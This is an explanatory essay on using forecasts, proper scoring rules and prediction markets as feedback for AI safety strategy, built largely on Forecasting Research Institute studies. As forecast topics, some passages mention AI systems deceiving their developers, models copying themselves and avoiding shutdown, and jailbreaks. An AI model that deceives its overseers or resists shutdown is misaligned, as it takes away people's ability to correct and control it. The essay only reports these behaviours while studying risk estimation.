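# Forecasts and Prediction Markets as Substitute Feedback for AI Safety Strategy

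## Why AI safety strategy lacks feedback and what forecasts could supply

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, including human extinction. Its interventions include technical research, laws, safeguards inside the companies that build AI, and grants that pay for any of these. AI safety strategy is the work of deciding which interventions deserve money and effort. In most fields, people correct such decisions by looking at results. A malaria charity, for example, can count cases before and after it hands out bed nets. People trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have nothing comparable to count, so some propose using forecasts instead. These forecasts are explicit probabilities, from people or markets with a record of accuracy, for events relevant to the risk.

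In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI safety with car safety. Engineers learn from crash tests, from test drives on quiet roads, and from faults that slip through, which usually cause a handful of accidents and a recall. An AI developer who changes a training method and then sees fewer deceptive answers learns much less, because the system may have become more honest, better at deception, or deceptive only where nobody would catch it. Good behaviour under human control also doesn't show what AI systems would do with a real chance to take control, and nobody can run a clean test of that.

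Jeff Kaufman, a donor in the effective altruism movement, made a similar complaint in a 2015 talk. Researchers might prove theorems they think safe AI requires, and win the respect of mathematicians, while working on the wrong theorems: "Everything will still seem like it's going well." In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), Kaufman withdrew much of the argument. The talk had mainly targeted one mathematical research programme and had overlooked that studying poorly understood risks could itself turn up useful work. The field had also since put more weight on experiments. The correction is fair, but an experiment can only show that a method works as intended in the laboratory. Estimating how much the method lowers the chance of extinction requires further guesses about which systems companies will build, whether they will adopt the method, and which failures would otherwise have been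 fatal.

### Why outcomes teach so little

AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there is no record to show how often such events happen or which precautions prevent them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the same difficulty with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI's arrival is a one-time event that has not yet happened, so no forecaster has a track record on it. The review cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

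The catastrophe may also come decades after a funder has spent the money. If it never comes, nobody can observe what would have happened had the funder spent the money on something else.

Even a funder who waited until the end of the century would learn little about whether an intervention had worked. Suppose the funder starts with a 50% chance that the intervention cuts the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 8%, and a 50% chance that it does nothing. Humanity has a 92% chance of surviving if the intervention works and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If humanity survives, Bayes' rule raises the funder's confidence that the intervention worked from 50% to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.90), or 50.5%. Extinction would imply a confidence of 44%, but no one would be alive to update. A conventional randomised trial would need roughly 3,200 worlds with the intervention and as many without it to distinguish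 an 8% risk from a 10% risk.

Theory may not make up for the missing feedback either. Kovarik (2024) asked what a formal model would need to include to inform certain arguments that AI will cause extinction. Each necessary condition made the model considerably more complex. Kovarik takes no position on whether the danger is real, but raises the possibility that its dynamics "might be invisible to current scientific methods".

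### The value of an intervention as a difference between forecasts

Let U stand for the ultimate question, the long-run outcome one cares about, such as whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. The value of an intervention is then the amount by which it lowers the probability of U:

value = P(U | not done) − P(U | done)

Each term is a conditional forecast, the probability of the event before the bar given that the event after it happens. A statistician who could observe thousands of worlds could estimate both probabilities from frequencies, but there is only one world, so the proposal is to ask forecasters for them.

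Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this difference Absolute Risk Mitigation in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They prefer it to a percentage reduction because halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 does a hundred times as much good as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. It also allows policies to be compared by how much risk they remove per dollar, although the policy that removes the most per dollar is not always the best choice. In their example, one policy costs $1 million and removes one percentage point of risk, while another costs $100 million and removes two. The first removes 50 times as much risk per dollar, but a government that has $100 million to spend and can choose only one policy should take the second.

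The formula requires more than most published forecasts contain. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that chance. Policymakers either adopt a policy or do not, so one of the formula's two terms always describes a world that never exists, and no later event can show that a forecaster got the difference right. The difference also measures the policy's effect only if the worlds with and without it are otherwise alike. Governments may pass strict AI laws when the danger looks worst, for example, so a forecaster could correctly expect more catastrophes in worlds with such laws, even if the laws help.

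### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be tested once its question resolves, meaning that the question is settled as yes or no by criteria fixed in advance. Ordinary questions resolve reliably. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found a definite yes or no for 98.6% of contracts past their closing date on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for bets on events.

Once enough questions have resolved, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happened. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 20%, the event happens about one time in five. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. About 38% of the Kalshi contracts resolved yes, so a person who answered "38%" to every question would have looked almost perfectly calibrated. A scoring rule assigns a number to each forecast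 based on the outcome, and it gives better scores to forecasters who can also tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The scoring rule must be chosen carefully, because forecasters may misreport their beliefs to improve their scores. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), begins with a rule that seems natural but rewards misreporting. A client asks a meteorologist for the probability of rain, p, and pays p if it rains and 1 − p if it does not. A meteorologist who believes the chance of rain is 20% can expect 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 from reporting 20%, but 0.80 from reporting 0%.

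Under a proper scoring rule the best expected score comes from stating one's true belief, provided that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the mathematics of such rules. The two best-known examples are penalties, so lower is better. With y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not:

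Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score. Some authors double the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 2.

To see why the Brier score makes honesty the best policy, let q be the forecaster's true belief. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

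(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only p, and the squared term vanishes only when p = q. The remainder, q(1 − q), reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of words can reduce it. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, relies on the same result. For the log score, the slope of the expected penalty is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is again zero only at p = q. The meteorologist who believes in a 20% chance of rain therefore faces these expected results:

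| Stated chance of rain | Naive payment (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 20% (honest) | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The Brier and log scores are both proper rules, so they favour honesty, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of rule matters most for small probabilities, where many estimates of extinction risk lie. Someone who believes 1% and states 0.1% raises their expected penalty by only 0.00008 under the Brier score, compared with 0.014 under the log score. Karger and colleagues recommend log scores for existential risk partly for this reason. They reject the suggestion to punish underestimates of such risks more than overestimates.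 That would reward forecasters for stating higher probabilities than they believe, and policymakers can add their own caution to an honest estimate.

Years of scoring have also identified people who forecast well. Superforecasters are generalists who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The term comes from the research of Philip Tetlock, one of Karger's co-authors. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, that the reverse is true of superforecasters, and that there is no evidence yet on how much weight to give each group.

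### How a prediction market works

A prediction market rewards accurate forecasts with money instead of a score. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the price is 20 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain 10 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells. Observers read the price they settle on as the probability of the event.

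Prediction market prices can move quickly when traders learn something. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a 2003 contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the US military research agency DARPA, would leave by the end of August. Early prices implied a 40% chance. The price rose to about 80 within minutes of the first press reports of a resignation, then fell towards 50 as the month passed without one. It closed at 96 on the day Poindexter submitted a resignation letter effective 29 August. The paper also reports that, in the last week before four US presidential elections, a University of Iowa market missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls.

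Prediction markets and scoring rules are closely related. Neyman's thesis describes a design by the economist Robin Hanson in which forecasters state their probabilities one after another, and each earns their own score minus the previous forecaster's score. Each forecaster thus acts as a trader who makes money by improving the current estimate and loses money by making it worse.

Reading a price as a probability requires some assumptions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that traders are indifferent to risk, and warn that prices can differ from probabilities when an event affects how much traders value money, as an AI catastrophe would. Prices also differ from observed frequencies in ways that depend on the subject. Across 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, Le found that prices in political markets are too close to 50%. By one of Le's estimates, a political contract priced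 at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of about 83%. In weather markets the error is in the opposite direction, and a price of 75 cents corresponds to about 69%. The bias towards 50% is generally stronger more than a month before resolution, so long-range AI prices may be unreliable if read as literal probabilities.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the most accurate probabilities available. For questions that run for months or years, however, Karger and colleagues favour polls, which statistically combine forecasts from individuals or teams. They cite evidence that polls tend to beat markets over such periods.

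### When a proxy counts as feedback

Scores and prices do their work on questions that resolve. The ultimate question resolves too late to guide anyone, so a strategist has to watch some proxy in its place, and plenty of proxies would teach nothing. One counts as feedback on an intervention only if it meets three conditions:

1. It can come out against the intervention.
2. Someone later checks it against something outside the forecasters' own beliefs.
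3. It has a credible connection to the outcome that matters.

A crash test meets all of these conditions. In Kaufman's example, the mathematicians' respect came from outside the group and might not have been given, but nobody had shown that it had anything to do with extinction. If a safety team counts the AI failures reported to it, and treats a rise as proof of better detection and a fall as proof of safer systems, no result can count against the team. A panel that estimates that a new law would lower extinction risk by two percentage points is addressing the right outcome and could have answered zero, but no event will ever show whether the estimate was right. Karger and colleagues propose having teams of forecasters predict one another's answers to such questions, which gives each team a score within days. They concede that teams may agree because they share misconceptions.

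It is hard to find forecasting questions that both provide an outside check and connect to the outcome. Questions that resolve within a year or two tend to have a debatable bearing on extinction, while those that clearly bear on it may take decades to resolve. Sarma and colleagues also stress that skill at short-term questions does not guarantee skill at long-term ones.

Four proposals try to get around this problem. Tetlock and others would write indicator questions, which resolve soon and whose answers should change one's estimate of the ultimate question. A second proposal is to judge an intervention by how much it shifts informed forecasters' estimates of the risk. Advocates of policy markets want traders to bet on what will happen if a policy goes ahead and if it does not. One advocate, Hanson, would let such markets choose government policy under a scheme called futarchy. Supporters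 of delayed payment would have funders reward work once they can judge its results, so that investors have a reason to predict early which work will earn the reward. Sceptics reply that all four merely move the original uncertainty into the choice of questions, the judgment of the forecasters or the verdict of whoever pays.

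## The case for short-term questions linked to long-run risk

Most forecasting research has focused on finding accurate forecasters and combining their answers well. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger and Tetlock work, argues that choosing better questions matters as much. An accurate forecast is of little use to a policymaker if it has no bearing on any decision. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with climate change. Nobody can wait until 2100 to learn whether climate change has killed or displaced two billion people, but the average global temperature in 2040 will be known decades earlier and should change estimates of the later outcome.

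AI risk has no obvious indicator comparable to global temperature for climate change. When FRI prepared its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, it asked experts to comment on draft questions. Their comments improved the questions but did not show which were the most informative. The conditional trees study was an attempt to find informative questions deliberately and measure how informative they are.

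### From interviews to questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, FRI interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. It found the experts through its funders and own contacts and does not present them as typical of the field. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 above 10%.

Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which FRI called the ultimate question. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely by some date, often 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee listed several, picked the best, and estimated the risk of extinction if that event happened. They repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram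 of events in which each outcome changes the probability of later ones. FRI promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

Interviewees mostly supplied rough ideas, and FRI staff wrote the resolution criteria. One expert imagined an AI system that does something deceptive after release, followed by an investigation which finds that it was no mistake. The written version resolves yes if any of three things happens by 2030:

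- An official or company inquiry finds that a system from one of the top three AI labs deceived its developers or users, or may have done so.
- An expert panel concludes that such a system hid its plans while causing at least $10,000 of damage.
- A top lab publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively.

The interviews yielded 75 questions, a few of which the team never finished wording. Eight superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1% or less, spent about a minute rating each question. FRI shortened the list using these ratings and rankings from five colleagues, who tried to predict which questions experts worried about AI would choose. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts took a shorter survey, so only four to six of them rated each question.

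The superforecasters carefully rated 13 of the interview questions. For comparison, they rated ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold.

### How to measure what an answer is worth

For each indicator question C, a rater stated the probability that it would resolve yes, P(C), and the probability of extinction if it did, P(U|C). The probability of extinction if it resolved no then follows, because a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they expect to hold later:

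P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

The value of information (VOI) is a measure of how far the rater expects the answer to move them. It builds on the log score. Suppose an answer changes someone's probability from p to q. If q is correct, a person who goes on stating p will incur a larger expected log penalty than one who states q. The difference is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

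KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when q = p and grows as the two move apart. Since the rater does not yet know the answer to C, VOI averages over both possibilities:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

A short-term question is therefore useful only if its answer is uncertain and would change estimates of long-run risk. A question about an alarming event adds little if nobody expects the event to happen.

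Raw VOI is hard to compare between people, because someone who is already nearly sure has little left to learn. A person who puts the risk at one in a million cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever raising it to 0.1%. FRI therefore divides VOI by the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certainty and highest at 50%:

H(U) = −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U))

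Entropy is the right divisor because it is the most that any answer could be worth. If we write out the logarithms in the VOI formula and apply the averaging rule above, the terms containing ln P(U) and ln(1 − P(U)) add up to H(U). The other terms add up to minus the entropy the rater expects to have left once C resolves. So

VOI = H(U) − expected entropy of U after learning C

VOI / H(U) is the share of the uncertainty about U that the rater expects a question's answer to remove. A question that settled U completely would leave no entropy, so its VOI would equal H(U).

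Take an invented forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 3%, gives C a 20% chance, and would raise the risk to 8% if C happened. If C does not happen, the risk must fall to (0.03 − 0.2 × 0.08) / 0.8 = 1.75%. The KL divergence is 0.0298 for a yes and 0.0031 for a no, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0298 + 0.8 × 0.0031 = 0.0085

The entropy of a 3% risk is 0.1347, so an average reduction of 0.0085 removes about 6.3% of it. The reduction holds only on average. A yes would make this forecaster less certain, because it would move the estimate from 3% to 8%, which is closer to even odds.

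### What the ratings showed

Among questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters rated the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = .025). Among questions resolving after 2030, the interview questions scored eleven times as high as the popular ones, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

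The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI systems will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts will then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. The second, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. The third, at 1.68%, was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, will double every two years until 2030. The best popular question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than humans to act as intended).

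The invented forecaster helps to show how large these scores are. In each row below, the starting risk is 3% and C has a 20% chance:

| Risk if C happens | Risk if it does not | Uncertainty removed | Similar score in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.75% | 6.3% | The top-rated question |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.1% | Average interview question for 2030 |
| 3.6% | 2.85% | 0.1% | Average popular question for 2030 |

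The ninefold difference is thus between a small amount of information and almost none. The comparison also somewhat favored the interview questions. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, forecasting sites do not set out to find questions with high VOI. FRI had collected 265 AI questions from such sites and chose its comparison set mainly by popularity. A harder test would compare the interview questions with the most informative ones a careful reader could pick from the 265.

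One superforecaster accounts for most of the second-highest score. This person gave the lock-out scenario a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That scenario therefore made up half of their extinction risk, and the formula gives a rating of 25%. The other seven ratings average about 0.5%. Without the outlier, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third. The top-rated question also ranked first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an outlier in a sample this small may represent a real body of opinion. That is possible, but eight people are too few to tell. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two individual questions differed by a statistically significant amount.

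The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute ratings and the same people's 20-minute ratings two months later was only 0.03, though ratings of questions with later dates were much steadier overall. Every superforecaster who gave the revenue question a one-minute rating scored it at zero, but it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. The one-minute ratings may therefore have eliminated 2030 questions that would have scored well with more thought. FRI's colleagues also guessed badly at the experts' views on the 2030 questions. The experts gave their second-highest 2030 score to a question that FRI had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list as a check.

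A more basic difficulty for anyone who wants feedback soon is that the experts gave lower scores to questions that resolve sooner. Their average score was 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070, a statistically significant difference (p = .043). Their top question, at 14.71%, was whether the world will still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. Even the superforecasters' top question, on a million deaths, has a 2050 deadline, and it could resolve yes sooner only if there were a disaster of the kind safety work is meant to prevent.

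### Looking for questions that would settle the argument

If sceptics and worried experts expected different things to happen by 2030, events would gradually show who was right. In April and May 2023, FRI investigated whether their expectations differed through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

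The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI, whom FRI found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The ultimate question was slightly broader than in the trees study because it covered not only extinction but also a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

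Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Every two weeks, participants had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions on which their disagreement might depend. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully.

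The sceptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public, rather than the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's main arguments well in a final survey.

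To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the amount by which two people should expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. Let a and b be the two people's probabilities for U. Their disagreement is what each would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's estimate, if the other were right:

D = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

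VOD is D today minus the D expected after C resolves. The expected D is an average of the yes and no cases, weighted by a compromise between the two people's estimates of P(C). If VOD is negative, learning the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will agree almost completely, so the question has 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

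The real participants found no such question. One of their best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

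The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in its summary of the project that no single question is likely to do much better, because people who knew of one would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this is not strictly true, but they disagree only about the next few years and agree on what would follow. The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about both. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If the finding came, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%.

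Much of the disagreement was about periods far beyond 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A question that resolves in 2030 can provide little evidence about whether such an outcome will come this century or several centuries later.

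The two sides also wanted to know different things. The table gives the share of uncertainty that the median member of each group expected an answer to remove:

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction risk at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
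| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0.00% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Will major powers be at war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Will experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by raw VOI and concluded that the two sides' top questions did not overlap. But the METR question comes second for the sceptics when questions are ranked by share of uncertainty, so the two groups shared at least one strong question.

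Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this probably reflects reasoning more than conformity, because if people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, some surprising evidence has probably appeared. But such a question is nearly circular as feedback. It is resolved by asking the same kind of people about the ultimate question again, so it provides no check outside their beliefs.

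Some indicators often mentioned in discussions of AI policy had no value to the median member of either group. These included US economic growth averaging 4% a year and a US law requiring developers to test AI systems before release. A campaigner who won such a law could not expect these forecasters to lower their estimates of the risk. However, the forecasters spent only ten minutes on the question, and may have thought that governments would pass the law only if AI had become more alarming.

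### An expected update is not evidence of a link

A question's VOI is calculated entirely from the forecaster's own numbers. A forecaster convinced that extinction depends on whether a certain AI company goes public would give that question a high VOI, even if the belief were baseless. Real events determine the answers to indicator questions, and those answers can count against an intervention, but the connection between the questions and extinction still rests on the forecasters' opinions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Many of the superforecasters they surveyed struggled at first to give logically possible answers.

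Forecasters don't always agree on whether a particular outcome would raise or lower long-run risk. The experts in the trees study thought that a world without aligned AGI in 2070 would be about 1.5 times as dangerous as they currently believed, presumably because it might contain unaligned AGI. The superforecasters thought it would be somewhat safer, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that this group took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

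Warning shots, meaning serious but survivable AI disasters, raise the same problem. The experts in the trees study would be nearly twice as worried about extinction if AI systems locked many people out of ordinary life. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) why, since such a shock might also push governments to act. FRI replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that such harm might not provoke a useful reaction. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would become less worried after a series of increasingly deadly AI incidents.

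When the concerned group spent an hour on the forecasts, its median estimate after such incidents was 17%, below its usual estimate of around 25%. On the ten-minute version of the question, the median was 37%. A strategist who saw these incidents happen would not know whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

Forecasters can also change their views on the ultimate question before any indicator resolves. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of their top questions. They would be about 11 times as worried as before if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as worried if none did. They started the exercise with an average extinction risk estimate of 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023. Two of the seven had raised their estimates roughly fourfold since then, either because of events in those months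 or because they had thought through the scenarios.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, views such shifts more favourably. In its example, an expert starts with a 10% estimate, considers a related event, and finds that their conditional estimates imply 13%. The essay counts this change of mind as information because the exercise has clarified what the expert thinks, so it applies the VOI formula to inconsistent answers as well.

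This can reward irrelevant questions. Suppose the expert first says 10%, then gives 13% if C happens and 13% if it does not. The answer to C makes no difference to the forecast, yet by the formula C removes 1.4% of the uncertainty, more than the average 2030 interview question in FRI's study. FRI avoids this by calculating P(U|not C) from the rater's other answers.

The essay is more persuasive on why people who see the same list of questions find different ones important. They may divide up the world differently, so two questions that seem almost the same to one person are separate issues to another. The essay proposes that people forecast on each other's trees to find out where they disagree.

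It also reports a small contest at a 2023 forecasting event, where participants rated questions written by other participants and by a version of the language model GPT-3.5 trained for the task. On average, they rated the model's questions as more informative. If that result holds up, AI could remove much of the labour of interviewing experts and drafting questions, which McCaslin and colleagues name as the main drawback of their method. It would still be uncertain whether the short-term questions are really linked to long-run risk.

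Even so, someone who has recorded conditional forecasts in advance, such as 8% if the answer is yes and 1.75% if it is no, cannot later treat both answers as good news. FRI did not require the links to be causal. Non-causal links are enough for prediction, but judging a policy by its effect on C raises further problems.

### What the answers due by 2030 could check

Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration resolve by 2030, as do many from the trees study, and the answers will show whose short-term forecasts were better. On the METR question, the sceptics' forecast was 1% and the concerned group's was 25%. By Bayes' rule, someone who now trusts the two groups equally should raise their trust in the concerned group from 50% to 96% if the answer is yes, but raise their trust in the sceptics only to 57% if it is no, because the concerned group also thought a no more likely. If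 most questions resolve uneventfully, as expected, many would have to resolve before we learned much about which group to trust, especially since related questions would tend to resolve together and so provide less independent evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group's success on the 2030 questions should raise trust in its estimate for 2100.

McCaslin and colleagues also propose to survey the participants again and see whether their new estimates of extinction risk match the ones they had said they would hold. This would usefully test whether people know what would change their minds, but not whether they were right to change them, since a forecaster could move from 3% to 8% exactly as predicted because of an event that had nothing to do with extinction.

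The question about deceptive AI has, as worded, already resolved yes, because it requires only a public report by a top lab that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively, and leading labs now publish such findings about their own models. The superforecasters had given a yes a 32% chance on average, and the experts 66%. On average, the superforecasters expected a yes to make them about three times as worried about extinction, while the experts expected to be 1.1 times as worried.

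FRI could therefore ask them now instead of waiting until 2030, but the result might be hard to interpret. The expert who suggested the question had in mind a released system that did something bad and an investigation into why. A lab that catches deception in its own tests also meets the written criteria, and forecasters who had pictured the more serious case may see no reason to update.

Another question from the interviews falls due at the end of 2026. It resolves yes if at least two of these three conditions hold:

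- Journals in the upper half by impact have published at least three review articles written entirely by AI.
- At least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of the most cited mechanical engineering papers of 2025 say they could not do their current research without AI.

The question did not pass the first round of rating, so the only recorded views on what its answer implies about extinction risk are snap judgements.

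FRI has also opened its questions to the public. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting site Metaculus, includes the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the probability of extinction if an indicator resolves yes and if it resolves no. These two estimates and the forecast on the indicator itself, P(C), are enough to calculate VOI. More forecasters should reduce the influence of any one outlier. But an indicator's resolution only determines which of the two conditional forecasts still applies. That forecast can't be scored until AI has caused the population to fall below 5,000 or the century has ended.

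A better test of the method would use ultimate questions that resolve quickly. Forecasters would state their conditional probabilities, then learn the answer to C and later the answer to U. If their conditional probabilities were accurate, then over many questions, learning C should improve their log scores on U by the amount that VOI predicts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend trying the method in fields where important questions resolve sooner. FRI has already run a conditional trees experiment on baseball games.

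## The case for judging an intervention by how far it moves the forecast

Anyone can check how an indicator question resolves, but the indicator's link to extinction rests on opinion. A more direct approach is to compare forecasts of the catastrophe with and without the intervention. Forecasters can estimate the change in the probability of catastrophe within weeks, even for laws and grants that are still only proposals.

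Researchers can make the comparison in two ways. They can collect paired forecasts by asking the same people, at the same sitting, how likely the catastrophe is with the intervention and without it. Or they can look for an announcement shift, a change in an existing forecast after someone announces the intervention. With an announcement shift, forecasters are reacting to a real event instead of an imagined one, but the result is much harder to interpret.

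### Asking for the risk with and without safeguards

The clearest example of paired forecasts concerns biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the estimate would change if language models gained certain abilities, and how it would change again if companies and governments took precautions. The median expert answered as follows:

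| Scenario | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study describes the safeguards in two parts. AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models (the files that let anyone run and alter a model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together these measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of what AI had added.

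That figure applies only in a world where AI already gives non-experts this ability. A funder who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a world by 2028 should count 0.085 points from it. Most of the experts expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, which would mean the safeguards achieve little in 2028. But most participants also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts may therefore be right about how much a safeguard helps and still misjudge its value, because they are wrong about how soon anyone will need it.

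The figures are also medians, and the difference between two medians may not be anyone's estimate of the effect. Suppose three experts put the risk without safeguards at 0.1%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.1%, 0.4% and 5%. The median falls by 0.85 percentage points, although two of the three expect the safeguards to have no effect. Calculating each expert's difference before summarising is safer.

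Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts a much vaguer pair of questions. In this Delphi study, the experts answered anonymously over several rounds and saw one another's reasons in between. For risks within their expertise, they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. They gave one estimate for "business as usual" and another for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". With mitigations, the estimated risk was about 10 percentage points lower for dangerous AI capabilities, at 12%, and 8 points lower for misaligned AI, at 9%. Expected severity was also lower for all 24 risks in the study, and every reduction was statistically significant.

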